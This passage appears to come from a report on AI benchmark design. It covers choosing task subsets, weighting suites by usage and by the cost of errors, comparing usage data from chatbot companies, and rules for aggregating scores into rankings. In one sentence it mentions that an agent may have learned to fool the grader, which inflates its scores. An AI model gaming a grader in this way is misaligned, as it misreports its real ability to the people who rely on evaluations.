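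Other researchers select tasks on which a group of models shows the same pattern of successes and failures as on the whole benchmark. Aggarwal and colleagues used this method to cut OSWorld from 295 tasks to 50. On models they had not used to select the tasks, the rank correlation was 0.98 and the average error in the score was 2.2 percentage points. But with 49 or 51 tasks, the error was over four points. Adding or removing one task should hardly change the error, so the 2.2 figure is probably partly luck.

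*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents work with people, offers a fixed set of 40 tasks that needs 17% of the usual runs. When sets like this were tested on models not used to choose them, about 19 in 20 pairs of models were in the same order as on the full benchmark, and scores were off by 3.3 points on average. Almost any balanced set of 40 tasks would have kept most of the order. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), a study of how to choose a coding agent on a budget, likewise cites earlier evidence that random sampling is hard to beat for previously untested systems.

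Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, explain why random subsets of tasks usually give accurate scores but are sometimes far off. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so a subset that happens to be easy raises nearly all their scores together. Averaging over more models doesn't remove this error. They propose running a few cheap models on a pool of tasks, drawing many random subsets, and keeping the one on which those models' average scores are closest to their averages on the whole pool. With 20% of the tasks, this reduced the average error from 3.65 points to 3.14 on ten agent benchmarks and from 2.11 to 1.73 on 44 text benchmarks.

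Subsets preserve rankings better than scores, partly because a shift that raises all scores equally leaves the ranking intact. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, the best selection methods had a rank correlation of 0.95 for new agents in general and 0.92 for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold. The share of the variation in full scores they predicted fell much further, from 90% to 65%.

All these figures measure agreement with the full benchmark, which may itself be wrong. If an invoice benchmark mostly tests whether agents can open the files, a good subset will rank agents by the same skill. Hardy and colleagues warn that a benchmark can be "reliable but invalid". *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* cites a 2025 finding that seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks either let agents pass without the ability being tested or gave credit for wrong results. The paper argues that such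 faults affect rankings less than scores, because a distortion that affects all agents equally doesn't change their order. That is true when a benchmark is too easy for every agent, but not when one agent has learned to fool the grader or the scaffold suits one model.

### When depth is the better choice

The case for breadth depends on treating a model's special strength on one benchmark as error. If the claim is only about the kind of work in that benchmark, that strength is part of what the test should measure. In the invented example, the variance to detect is then 1 + 1 = 2. Ten tasks from the benchmark give an R of 0.69, and 90 tasks give 2/(2 + 9/90), or 0.95. The same 90 results give an R of only 0.48 for ranking models in general.

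Detecting a rare ability also requires many tasks in one area. Suppose a model can solve one in 20 of the hardest problems in some field, and its successes are independent. If a suite has ten such problems, there is a 60% chance that the model solves none of them and looks the same as a model without the ability. With 90 problems the chance falls to about 1%, but adding benchmarks in other fields doesn't change it.

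Selecting tasks for their value in ranking makes new abilities harder to detect. The rule of keeping tasks with pass rates from 30% to 70% removes the tasks that almost no agent has solved, where a new ability would show up first. In the study behind that rule, subsets of the hardest tasks were the worst at preserving the ranking, with an average correlation of 0.64. Those tasks are still the right ones for finding out whether any system can do them yet.

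Long tasks can show differences between models that short ones miss. If one model gets 99% of single steps right and another gets 98%, a test of single steps separates them by one point. On tasks with 50 steps that must all succeed, they would score about 61% and 36% if the steps were independent. A suite of short tasks could miss this difference even if it covered many fields.

Long tasks are also slow to run, and there may be less room to cut them. Aggarwal and colleagues needed 52 of the 63 tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop tasks, to meet the standard they met with 50 of 295 tasks on the original OSWorld. The highest-scoring settings of GPT-6 Astra took 15 to 20 minutes per task. The OSWorld comparison is only weak evidence that long tasks need larger samples, since 26 of 143 tasks were enough on CUA-World, which also tests long tasks. The share needed on OSWorld 2.0 may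 be high only because the benchmark has few tasks to begin with.

Testers of dangerous capabilities often want to know whether a system can carry out a particular kind of attack at all, not how it ranks against other systems. They therefore build deep tests of one area, such as cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into.

Having more tasks in each benchmark also helps when testing safeguards that rarely fail. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, at least 95% of the tested entries passed 28 of the tasks, and 26 of those were about resisting unsafe pressure or reporting misconduct. The study lists them as candidates for replacement because they do little to help rank the models, but they are worth keeping for safety tests.

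A tester who needs both a general ranking and a check on one danger can split the budget and report the two results separately. With the invented variances, 200 tasks spread over 20 benchmarks give an R of 0.91, while 100 tasks over ten benchmarks give 0.84. The other 100 tasks can then go to a single dangerous capability. If the model shows that capability on one task in 20, the chance of missing it would be below 1%.

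## How can a suite be weighted by what the system will be used for?

To weight a suite by use, testers can estimate how often each kind of task will come up and give it that share of the overall score. The suite then resembles the deployment distribution, at least in its broad proportions. But these weights don't reflect how much harm a mistake would do, so someone has to set a weight for harm separately.

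### Three tasks and three weightings

Suppose a health charity needs a system for writing, coding and medical advice. It has tested two systems, and each score is the share of tasks the system got right.

| | Writing | Coding | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| System B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Which system leads depends on the weights.

| Weighting | Writing | Coding | Medical advice | A | B |
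|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| By use | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| By use, with medical errors counted tenfold | 32% | 16% | 53% | 0.69 | 0.78 |

B wins easily with equal weights. But 60% of the charity's requests are for writing, where A is better, so weighting by use puts A just ahead. If the charity considers a medical error ten times as bad as any other error, B leads again.

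It may be easier to count errors. In 100 typical requests, A makes 6 errors in writing, 12 in coding and 4 in medical advice, or 22 in total. B makes 12, 9 and 2, or 23 in total. When each medical error counts as ten, A's total rises to 58 and B's to only 41. In general, the weight of a kind of task t is proportional to

p(t) × c(t)

where p(t) is how often the task comes up and c(t) is the cost of getting it wrong. The multiplier doesn't have to be anywhere near ten to matter here. B overtakes A as soon as a medical error counts more than 1.5 times as much as another error.

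The charity can estimate p from its records, but not c, because how serious an error is depends on what happens to the patient and on how much the charity cares about that compared with a bug in its website. If it publishes only the final weight of 53%, readers can't tell whether it gets many medical questions or gets a few and considers errors on them very serious. If it publishes p and c separately, readers who accept p but dispute c can work out their own result.

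Chris von Csefalvay, who works with pharmaceutical and medical technology companies, asks his clients questions that include what the model's three most common tasks will be and, separately, what the consequences of failing at each would be (von Csefalvay, 2025, *SOYA*). Giving each task a single multiplier for the consequences of failure is still crude. It treats every medical error as equally serious, so it deals badly with rare failures that are far worse than the rest.

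### What usage logs record

The most direct way to estimate p is to sample real requests, sort them by type and count them. The largest published counts come from the companies that run the chatbots.

OpenAI uses a language model to sort a million ChatGPT messages a month into 23 types, grouped into seven topics. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports from files OpenAI released in October 2026 that practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and fitness questions, made up 28.1% of messages in September. Writing made up 21.4%, images and other media 8.8%, and help with programming, maths and data analysis only 4.6%. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, puts information seeking at about one message in five. Only 32.2% of all messages were for work. Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, reports that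 making decisions was the largest activity among work messages in the United States, at 21.6%, followed by advice at 9.0% and computer tasks at 6.7%.

These figures leave out many users a tester might care about. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. The sample also excludes use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and it excludes minors and anyone who has deleted their account or refused to let OpenAI train on their data.

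Anthropic publishes similar counts for Claude in its Economic Index. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) matched conversations to the tasks of US occupations and found that 35% of those on its consumer site, Claude.ai, involved computing or mathematical work. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations from ordinary chat and from Cowork, a product for longer tasks, by what Claude produced.

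| Source | Unit | Main shares | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, September 2026 | Messages | Practical guidance 28.1%, writing 21.4%, information about 20%, technical help 4.6% | Business accounts, Codex |
| Claude.ai, February 2026 | Conversations | Computing and mathematical work 35% | Software that calls Claude directly, which Anthropic counts separately |
| Claude chat and Cowork, spring 2026 | Conversations | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11% | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent |

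Technical work is about 5% of use on ChatGPT and 35% on Claude. The companies' different definitions of the category can hardly explain a sevenfold difference. Artificial Analysis gives coding 25% of its Intelligence Index, which is too much for the average ChatGPT user and perhaps too little for the average Claude user. The gap of 30 percentage points is also far too wide for the D/2 bound to guarantee that any realistic lead holds when someone applies one service's weights to the other.

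The shares also depend on what is counted. OpenAI counts messages and Anthropic counts conversations. In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, but the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Counting messages would give the conversation about 13 times the weight of the session, although each produces one post. Among work conversations, those about building apps use more than three times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the median conversation, and explanations use about a fifth as many. Counting tokens instead of conversations would therefore raise the weight of app building about fifteenfold relative to explanations.

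For a buyer, the best unit for weighting a suite is usually a piece of work that someone would accept or reject, because each task in the suite represents one.

With a million messages, chance hardly affects each category's share, but mistakes by the model that sorts the messages can distort it. Suppose 1% of messages are about medication doses, and the model recognises all of them but also puts 2% of other messages in that category. The reported share would be about 3%. These errors matter most for rare tasks, some of which have the highest stakes. People can check for them by sorting a few hundred messages themselves, with extra examples from the rare categories.

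Even a perfect count helps little if the suite has no benchmark for a common kind of task. Practical guidance is the largest category on ChatGPT, but none of the nine evaluations in the Intelligence Index tests everyday how-to advice or tutoring. Reporting the gap is safer than rescaling the other weights to add up to 1, which assumes that a system does as well on the missing tasks as on the rest. If a suite covers 70% of requests and a system averages 80 out of 100 on those, its average over all requests could be anywhere from 56 to 86.

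### Job lists

Testers can also start from the work that people do, whether or not they use AI for it. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, describes the tasks in each job. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, count about 19,500 task statements and some 300 broader activities in it. Testers can combine these with figures on employment or pay to give each kind of work a weight that doesn't depend on any AI company's customers.

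Weights based on employment can differ greatly from weights based on usage. Anthropic reports that computing and mathematical occupations make up 4% of US jobs but roughly 30% of Claude use. Management makes up 7% of jobs and 4% of Claude sessions. A suite weighted by employment would test systems on much work that people rarely give them, including physical work that a language model can't do.

Uuk and colleagues point out that O*NET has separate entries for "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them. If every entry had equal weight, this work would count twice. They also warn that such a list has to be kept up to date, because new products create new tasks.

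Jobs are also only a rough guide to what individual workers ask for. TechInformed describes an OpenAI study of more than 800,000 work messages from US users, in which almost 17% concerned tasks from an occupation other than the user's own. After OpenAI removed activities that most jobs share, such as writing and scheduling, the figure was over 40%. So a firm that employs only accountants can't assume its staff will ask only about accounting. A list of jobs also doesn't cover use outside work, which makes up two thirds of consumer ChatGPT messages.

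### Two suites built from paid work

Sampling finished work avoids some of these problems, because someone wanted each piece enough to pay for it. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both do this.

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GDPval in 2025. They chose 44 mostly digital occupations with high total pay from nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation compared an AI system's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. At launch, graders judged the best system, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, but reports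 it separately from its index.

GDPval uses pay to choose the occupations but not to weight them. The public part has 220 tasks, five for each of 44 occupations, so every occupation has about 2.3% of the weight, however many people work in it. The tasks also come with full instructions, whereas much of a real job is finding out what the client or manager wants.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, consists of 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as product design, architecture, video and data analysis. The average project took the freelancer about 29 hours and cost about $630. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The score is the percentage of projects that pass.

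When the benchmark launched, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about six points either way, so the difference is too large to be due to chance.

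Each project has the same weight in that score, whatever its price. Mazeika and colleagues also added up the prices of the accepted projects, and the best agent at launch had earned a little over 1% of the total. Weighting by money cut its result roughly in half because the projects it completed were cheaper than average. The index leaves out work that depends on talking to the client or belonging to a team, and freelance projects are not a random sample of office work.

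The top scores on the two suites, about a month apart in 2025, were 47.6% and 2.5%, though both suites consisted of real, paid, digital work. The Remote Labor Index has longer projects, more design and media work, and a different standard for passing. So anyone building a suite from paid work still has to choose which paid work to include, and a reader can't tell from either percentage how much of a company's work a system could do.

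### A weighting for banks

A company with no usage data of its own can adapt public benchmarks to its industry. Hudson (2026) does this for banking in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, using published scores for 288 models on 452 benchmarks. He assigned each benchmark to one or more of O*NET's 41 broadest work activities, such as "Analyzing Data or Information", and the activities to 38 areas of banking from an industry standard. A bank looking for a model to help with compliance can then see a score for that area instead of an overall rank.

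Each benchmark b has a weight

w(b) = discrimination × coverage × recency

where all three factors run from 0 to 1. Discrimination is high if the top ten recent models have widely spread scores, coverage is the share of recent models with a score on the benchmark, and recency is high if the newest models have taken it. This automatically removes saturated benchmarks. Within each area of banking, all the work activities count equally by default.

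None of these factors measures how much the bank needs the skill. A specialist compliance test that separates models well (0.9) but has few results (0.2), mostly from older models (0.3), gets a weight of 0.054. A general test with 0.6 on all three gets 0.216, four times as much. Hudson acknowledges that niche tests lose weight this way even if they are highly relevant to finance. The result is specific to banking because of how he assigned benchmarks to activities and areas, which he did by judgment.

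Hudson also admits to double counting. A benchmark assigned to several activities affects the score for each, and nothing corrects for the overlap. The 452 benchmarks have 1,750 assignments, or almost four each on average. For example, MMLU counts towards analysing data, judging quality and using relevant knowledge. All three are among the six activities in the Business Analysis area, so MMLU enters that area's score at least three times.

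Suppose, for simplicity, that an area has three equally weighted activities, each with two equally weighted benchmarks, one of which is always MMLU. MMLU then has half the total weight, and each of the other three benchmarks has a sixth. Some of MMLU's extra weight may be justified if all three activities need the general knowledge it tests. But a model with high scores on all three activities has not passed three independent tests, though a reader of the profile could easily think it has.

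The assignments produce other odd results. Trade Banking and Wholesale Trading both depend only on analysing data, so each model gets the same score in both. The area for fulfilling product orders depends only on "Assisting and Caring for Others", whose 21 benchmarks include tests of health advice and translation. Of the 41 activities, 17 have no public benchmark, including negotiating and coaching.

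Hudson tested whether the formula matters by comparing it with simpler ones, including one that gives every benchmark equal weight. The model rankings correlated above 0.90, so the choice of formula changes little overall. But this check didn't vary the assignments, which are more doubtful. He presents the scores as a way to draw up a shortlist, and expects a bank to test the models on its own work before choosing one. A rough weighting is probably good enough for drawing up a shortlist, as long as the list isn't very short.

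### Is current use the right guide?

People tend not to bring a system tasks it is bad at, so weighting a suite by use gives those tasks little weight, and a developer who improves on them gains little in the overall score. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), an analysis of 207,000 research sessions, provides evidence of this. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used AI most where the model already performed well, and not on the problems they called hardest. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that Anthropic had a language model rate how well AI could do each research task. The top fifth of tasks got two to four times as much use as scientists' working time would predict, and the bottom fifth, which includes most physical work, got almost no use.

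This is a problem for anyone measuring progress towards work that AI can't yet do, but not for a buyer who wants to know which system will do best next month at what the staff already ask for. Those measuring progress can weight by working time instead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that, in the same study, data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions but an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time. Working time includes laboratory bench work, which testers of language models would first have to remove. A company can also reserve, say, 20% of the weight for tasks that its staff would like to hand over to AI but currently don't.

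Use also changes, sometimes because of the system being tested. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of ChatGPT messages about images and other media rose to 7.8% after OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026, and was 8.8% by September. The share about writing fell from 34.1% to 21.4% between July 2024 and September 2026, an average of about half a percentage point a month. In the charity's example, A's usage-weighted lead disappears once 3.3 points of weight move from writing to medical advice, which could take about seven months at that rate.

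Some of these shifts are only moves between products. Anthropic reports that since August 2025, the share of computing tasks has fallen by 18% on Claude.ai and risen by 14% among developers who connect to Claude directly. Other shifts depend on the date or the day of the week. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use of Claude rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to nearly 50% at weekends. The March edition of the Economic Index drew on a single week in February, so weights based on it would miss the tax season.

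Testers can average usage over a whole year to account for seasonal changes, and update the weights when usage changes permanently. Both take little work if testers keep the score for each kind of task, because they can then apply new weights without running any system again. They only need new tests when people start using the system for a kind of work that the suite doesn't cover.

A harder problem is that outsiders can't inspect the logs. OpenAI lets anyone reuse its totals (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, 2026) and publishes the instructions for the model that sorts messages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) adds shares for 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. But nobody outside the company can read the messages to check the sorting. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that a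 handful of companies hold most of this kind of data and that their published analyses often answer the companies' own questions. Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of Claude use, but its own staff still collected the data.

Researchers can get some usage data without relying on the companies by asking users directly. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States agreed to share a year of ChatGPT conversations. Health was the largest of 28 subjects, accounting for one conversation in ten. OpenAI's seven topics have no health category, so someone weighting a suite by those topics alone wouldn't see how common health questions are. People who volunteer their conversations may differ from those who don't, and some may avoid sensitive questions because researchers will see them. Still, the panel is a useful check on OpenAI's data because the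 two probably have different errors.

A buyer with its own records can use those instead of either source. The charity could sort 400 of its requests by hand. If it found shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, A's estimated lead would be 0.01, with a 95% interval from about −0.001 to 0.021, even if the scores were exact. The charity couldn't confidently choose A on that basis, but it would know that the two systems are nearly equal on ordinary use and that the decision depends on how seriously it takes medical errors.

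Different users will still need different weights. More than one in ten ChatGPT messages in Brazil and Colombia involve images or other media, well above the world average. Even people in the same profession use different services differently. In *Science at the Frontier*, a study of 1,819 academic scientists on ChatGPT, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages. On Claude, the largest research use was data analysis. The ChatGPT and Claude studies count and classify use differently, so part of the contrast may not be real, but a single "scientist" weighting would be hard to defend on this evidence.

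Testers can publish several weightings, for example for a typical consumer, a software company and a hospital, along with the separate scores so that readers can apply their own weights. If there are only a few kinds of task, testers can also state exactly which weights put each system ahead. In the charity's example, A leads only if the weight on writing is more than 50% plus half the weight on medical advice. If medical advice gets 10%, writing must get more than 55%.

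Free choice of weights also makes it easy to cheat, because a salesperson for either system could find a reasonable-looking weighting that ranks that system first. Buyers can protect themselves by writing down their usage shares and error costs before they see any scores, and by asking sellers for the score on each kind of task rather than a total.

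## How should scores on different tasks be combined into a ranking?

An aggregation rule turns many scores into one score or ranking. The most common rule is the weighted average, which works well if the scores are on comparable scales and testers can justify the weights, for example by how often each kind of work comes up in use. If the scales aren't comparable, testers can rank systems by how often they beat each other. But such rankings can change when someone adds another system, and the pairwise results can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. It is worth checking whether a ranking holds under other reasonable rules and weights before relying on it.

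### How much does the choice matter?

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) recomputed the SuperGLUE ranking using only some of its eight benchmarks. Across the 70 possible suites of four benchmarks, six different models came first at least once, and almost 60 of the 70 top-three rankings differed from one another. Many of the 55 or so models were transformers with small design changes, so their scores were probably close enough for a change of benchmarks to reorder them.

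Current suites also have several leaders. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its Intelligence Index with these weights and leaders:

| Evaluation | Category | Weight | Leader | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1812 (rating) |
| AutomationBench-AA | Knowledge work | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon | 78% |
| GDP.pdf | Knowledge work | 5% | Muse Wonder Full | 33% |
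| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Science | 15% | GPT-6 Astra | 63% |
| CritPt v2 hard subset | Science | 10% | GPT-6 Astra | 72% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | General | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 |
| HLE-Diamond | General | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% |

Each of six models leads at least one of the nine evaluations. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest total, at 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 57. Opus leads Astra by 46% to 42% on FrontierCode, which tests whether the maintainer of a software project would accept an agent's change. Astra leads by 63% to 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests research work at a command line. If Opus's overall lead is exactly one point, moving 12.5 percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science would erase it.

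The new version also widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5. The best such model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46, although its developer had not yet released the parameters. The best models with released parameters were 26 points behind the leader.

The new weights alone can't explain this change, because Artificial Analysis changed several things at once:

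- It added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science.
- It replaced or revised HLE, AA-Omniscience and CritPt.
- It removed GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR, and spread the weights over the new set.
- It based most of the index on private tests or held-out answers for the first time.

In the published scores, Opus leads Kimi by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science and by at least 18 on FrontierCode, where no open-weight model scored above 28%. These two new benchmarks each carry 15% of the weight, so together they account for at least 6.45 points of the 12-point gap. HLE-Diamond adds 3.1 points and CritPt 1.6. To measure the effect of the weights alone, someone would have to change them while keeping the models and evaluations fixed.

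Some recent benchmarks test how much their rankings change under different weightings. *SQBench* (Sun, 2026) tested 27 model configurations on 220 tasks at three levels, with basic skills given 20% of the weight in the main score, combined skills 60% and business scenarios 20%. Kimi K3 came first under this weighting and four others, and each alternative ranking had a correlation of at least 0.936 with the main one. The middle of the table was less stable. By Sun's figures, Qwen3.7-Plus is 16th on the main score but joint eighth if all 220 tasks count equally.

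*NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models on managing digital ownership tokens. In each of its 213 tasks, the model must decide whether to act, decline or ask the user a question. Each of these three kinds of task counts for a third of the main score, although only 13 tasks call for a question. The same three models led under all three weightings tested, while Claude Haiku 5.5 moved between fourth and sixth. The top three scored 0.923, 0.894 and 0.776, but the next three all scored between 0.748 and 0.767, so a small change could reorder them.

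*HandWorldBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that generate video of hands moving objects, and reports the same leader under every aggregation scheme tried. Its score averages 17 measures within six categories and then averages the categories. One measure, whether objects look the same when they reappear, applies to only 22 of the 500 test cases but has a twelfth of the weight. It accounts for half of the leader's 3.3-point lead, though without it the lead over the same rival would still be about two points.

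These checks make the top places more credible, but each benchmark's developers chose which alternatives to try, and a system that still ranks first under four other weightings may not under a fifth.

### Five rules, three winners

Changing the rule can matter as much as changing the weights. Suppose three systems have these scores out of 100:

| | Coding | Law | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 60 | 40 |
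| System B | 60 | 64 | 42 |
| System C | 55 | 63 | 50 |

Five common rules, with equal weights, give three different winners:

| Rule | A | B | C | Assumption about scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | **65.0** | 55.3 | 56.0 | A point is worth the same on every benchmark |
| Normalised mean | 0.33 | 0.44 | **0.58** | The gap between best and worst is worth the same on every benchmark |
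| Mean win rate | 33% | **67%** | 50% | Only the order on each benchmark matters |
| Pairwise majority | Loses to both | **Beats both** | Beats A | Only the order on each benchmark matters |
| Worst case | 40 | 42 | **50** | Equal scores on different benchmarks are equally good |

A has the highest arithmetic mean because its 35-point lead over B in coding outweighs its small losses in law and science. Among equally weighted benchmarks, those with more widely spread scores generally have more influence on a ranking by mean. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) adds that points may be easier to gain on one benchmark than on another, and the mean then rewards progress on the easier one more. Dehghani and colleagues object that averaging also favours all-rounders, since one very bad result can pull a specialist that some users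 would want far down the ranking.

The normalised mean puts the benchmarks on a common scale before averaging. One way is to replace each score s with

(s − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where the lowest and highest scores are those of the tested systems on that benchmark. The law scores lie within four points of each other and the coding scores within 40, so a point in law now counts ten times as much as a point in coding. That makes sense if the law scores are close because progress there is hard, but not if the systems are about equally good at law and the differences are noise.

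This version of the rule also depends on which other systems are tested. Suppose a fourth system scores 55 in coding, 60 in law and 0 in science. The lowest science score falls from 40 to 0, which shrinks C's advantage in science. The normalised means become 0.60 for A, 0.66 for B and 0.58 for C, so C drops from first place to third even though the scores of A, B and C haven't changed. Testers can avoid this by using fixed reference points, such as the scores of random guessing and of human experts.

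HELM uses mean win rate, which is the share of comparisons that a system wins, with one comparison against each rival on each benchmark. B wins four of its six comparisons. If there are no ties, this gives the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below it on each ballot. Both are ordinal rules, which use only the order of the systems on each benchmark, while cardinal rules such as the mean also use the size of the gaps. An ordinal rule works even if one benchmark reports percentages and another reports seconds, but it counts A's 35-point win over B in coding the same as B's one-point win over C in law.

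Pairwise majority compares two systems at a time, and the one that does better on more benchmarks wins. B beats A in law and science, and beats C in coding and law. No other system can affect these results, which is the rule's main advantage over mean win rate.

The worst-case rule ranks each system by its lowest score. Using the lowest benchmark score is milder than using the lowest score on any single task, but it still requires the benchmarks to have comparable scales, because a 50 on a hard science test may be a better result than a 60 on an easy law test.

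Similar reasoning applies to rules that set minimum standards. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) graded nine models on 100 investment-banking jobs, using about 150 criteria per job. The best model, GPT-5.4, met a little over half of the criteria but met every critical criterion on only 2% of the jobs. For a bank that can't send a client work with a critical error, the 2% figure is more useful than the average.

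### Arrow's theorem

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can have a short list of desirable properties all at once. Zhang and Hardt apply the theorem to suites by treating benchmarks as voters and models as candidates. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply it to measures such as accuracy and speed, so that each measure is a voter. If there are at least three voters and three systems, no ordinal rule can meet all of these conditions:

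- It produces a complete ranking without contradictions, whatever the votes are.
- If every voter ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- No single voter always determines the outcome.

Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine benchmarks and three systems, here called X, Y and Z. They later add a fourth system, W.

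| Number of benchmarks | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

Before W is added, X and Y have ten wins each and Z has seven. X beats W on six benchmarks and Y beats it on all nine, so Y now leads X by 19 wins to 16. (The paper gives X 17, which doesn't affect the order.) Adding W breaks the tie between X and Y even though the order of X, Y and Z on each benchmark stays the same. Mean win rate therefore violates the condition that the ranking of two systems should depend only on those two systems.

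Pairwise majority meets that condition but does not produce a ranking here, because the results form a cycle. X beats Y by six benchmarks to three, Y beats Z by seven to two, and Z beats X by five to four. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover the arithmetic mean, because the mean uses the size of the scores, not just their order. A third system's scores can't change how the mean ranks two others. However, the mean assumes that different tasks are scored on comparable scales, which can't be confirmed from the scores alone.

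Gordienko and colleagues found both problems in real results from HELM's version of MMLU, the test with 57 subjects. These are three models' results on formal logic:

| | Accuracy | Time per answer (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If lower times and shorter answers are better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so a majority vote produces a cycle. A majority vote also ignores the size of each difference. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its answers are a fraction of a byte shorter, although GPT-4 is 25 percentage points more accurate, a trade few users would accept. Giving accuracy three votes would remove the cycle, but only because accuracy would then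 decide every comparison.

The team found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They checked every trio of models with complete data under 20 combinations of three measures, which gave them tens of thousands of chances to find a cycle in each subject. Cycles therefore exist in most subjects, but this doesn't show that a given trio of models is likely to form one.

They also found rank flips, in which adding a model reverses the order of two others. For each subject, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average place on accuracy, time and length, and then added one more model. In high school world history, adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 models, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude 3 Opus down a place on speed without affecting GPT-3.5's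 place. Flips occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects, counting a subject if any of the 105 pairs among its 15 models changed order.

### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt then measured how easily irrelevant changes can alter a ranking. Their diversity measure is 0 if every benchmark in a suite ranks the models in the same order, and 1 if the orders are as unrelated as random ones.

For suites that average scores, the irrelevant change is to replace some of a benchmark's correct answers with random ones. This narrows the gaps between models on that benchmark but should keep their order, so it has the same effect on the overall ranking as reducing the benchmark's weight. A computer search then looked for the reductions that would change the ranking most, and could cut a benchmark's influence by 99% or more.

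| Suite | Diversity | Pairs of models that switch order | Largest move, as a share of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |

OpenLLM, a leaderboard for open-weight models, combines six benchmarks on subjects as different as common sense and mathematics. GLUE's parts are more alike. Across seven such suites, Zhang and Hardt report a correlation of 0.96 between diversity and the share of pairs that switch order. That is a small sample, and their plots also include artificial suites with identical or random scores, which probably strengthen the correlation.

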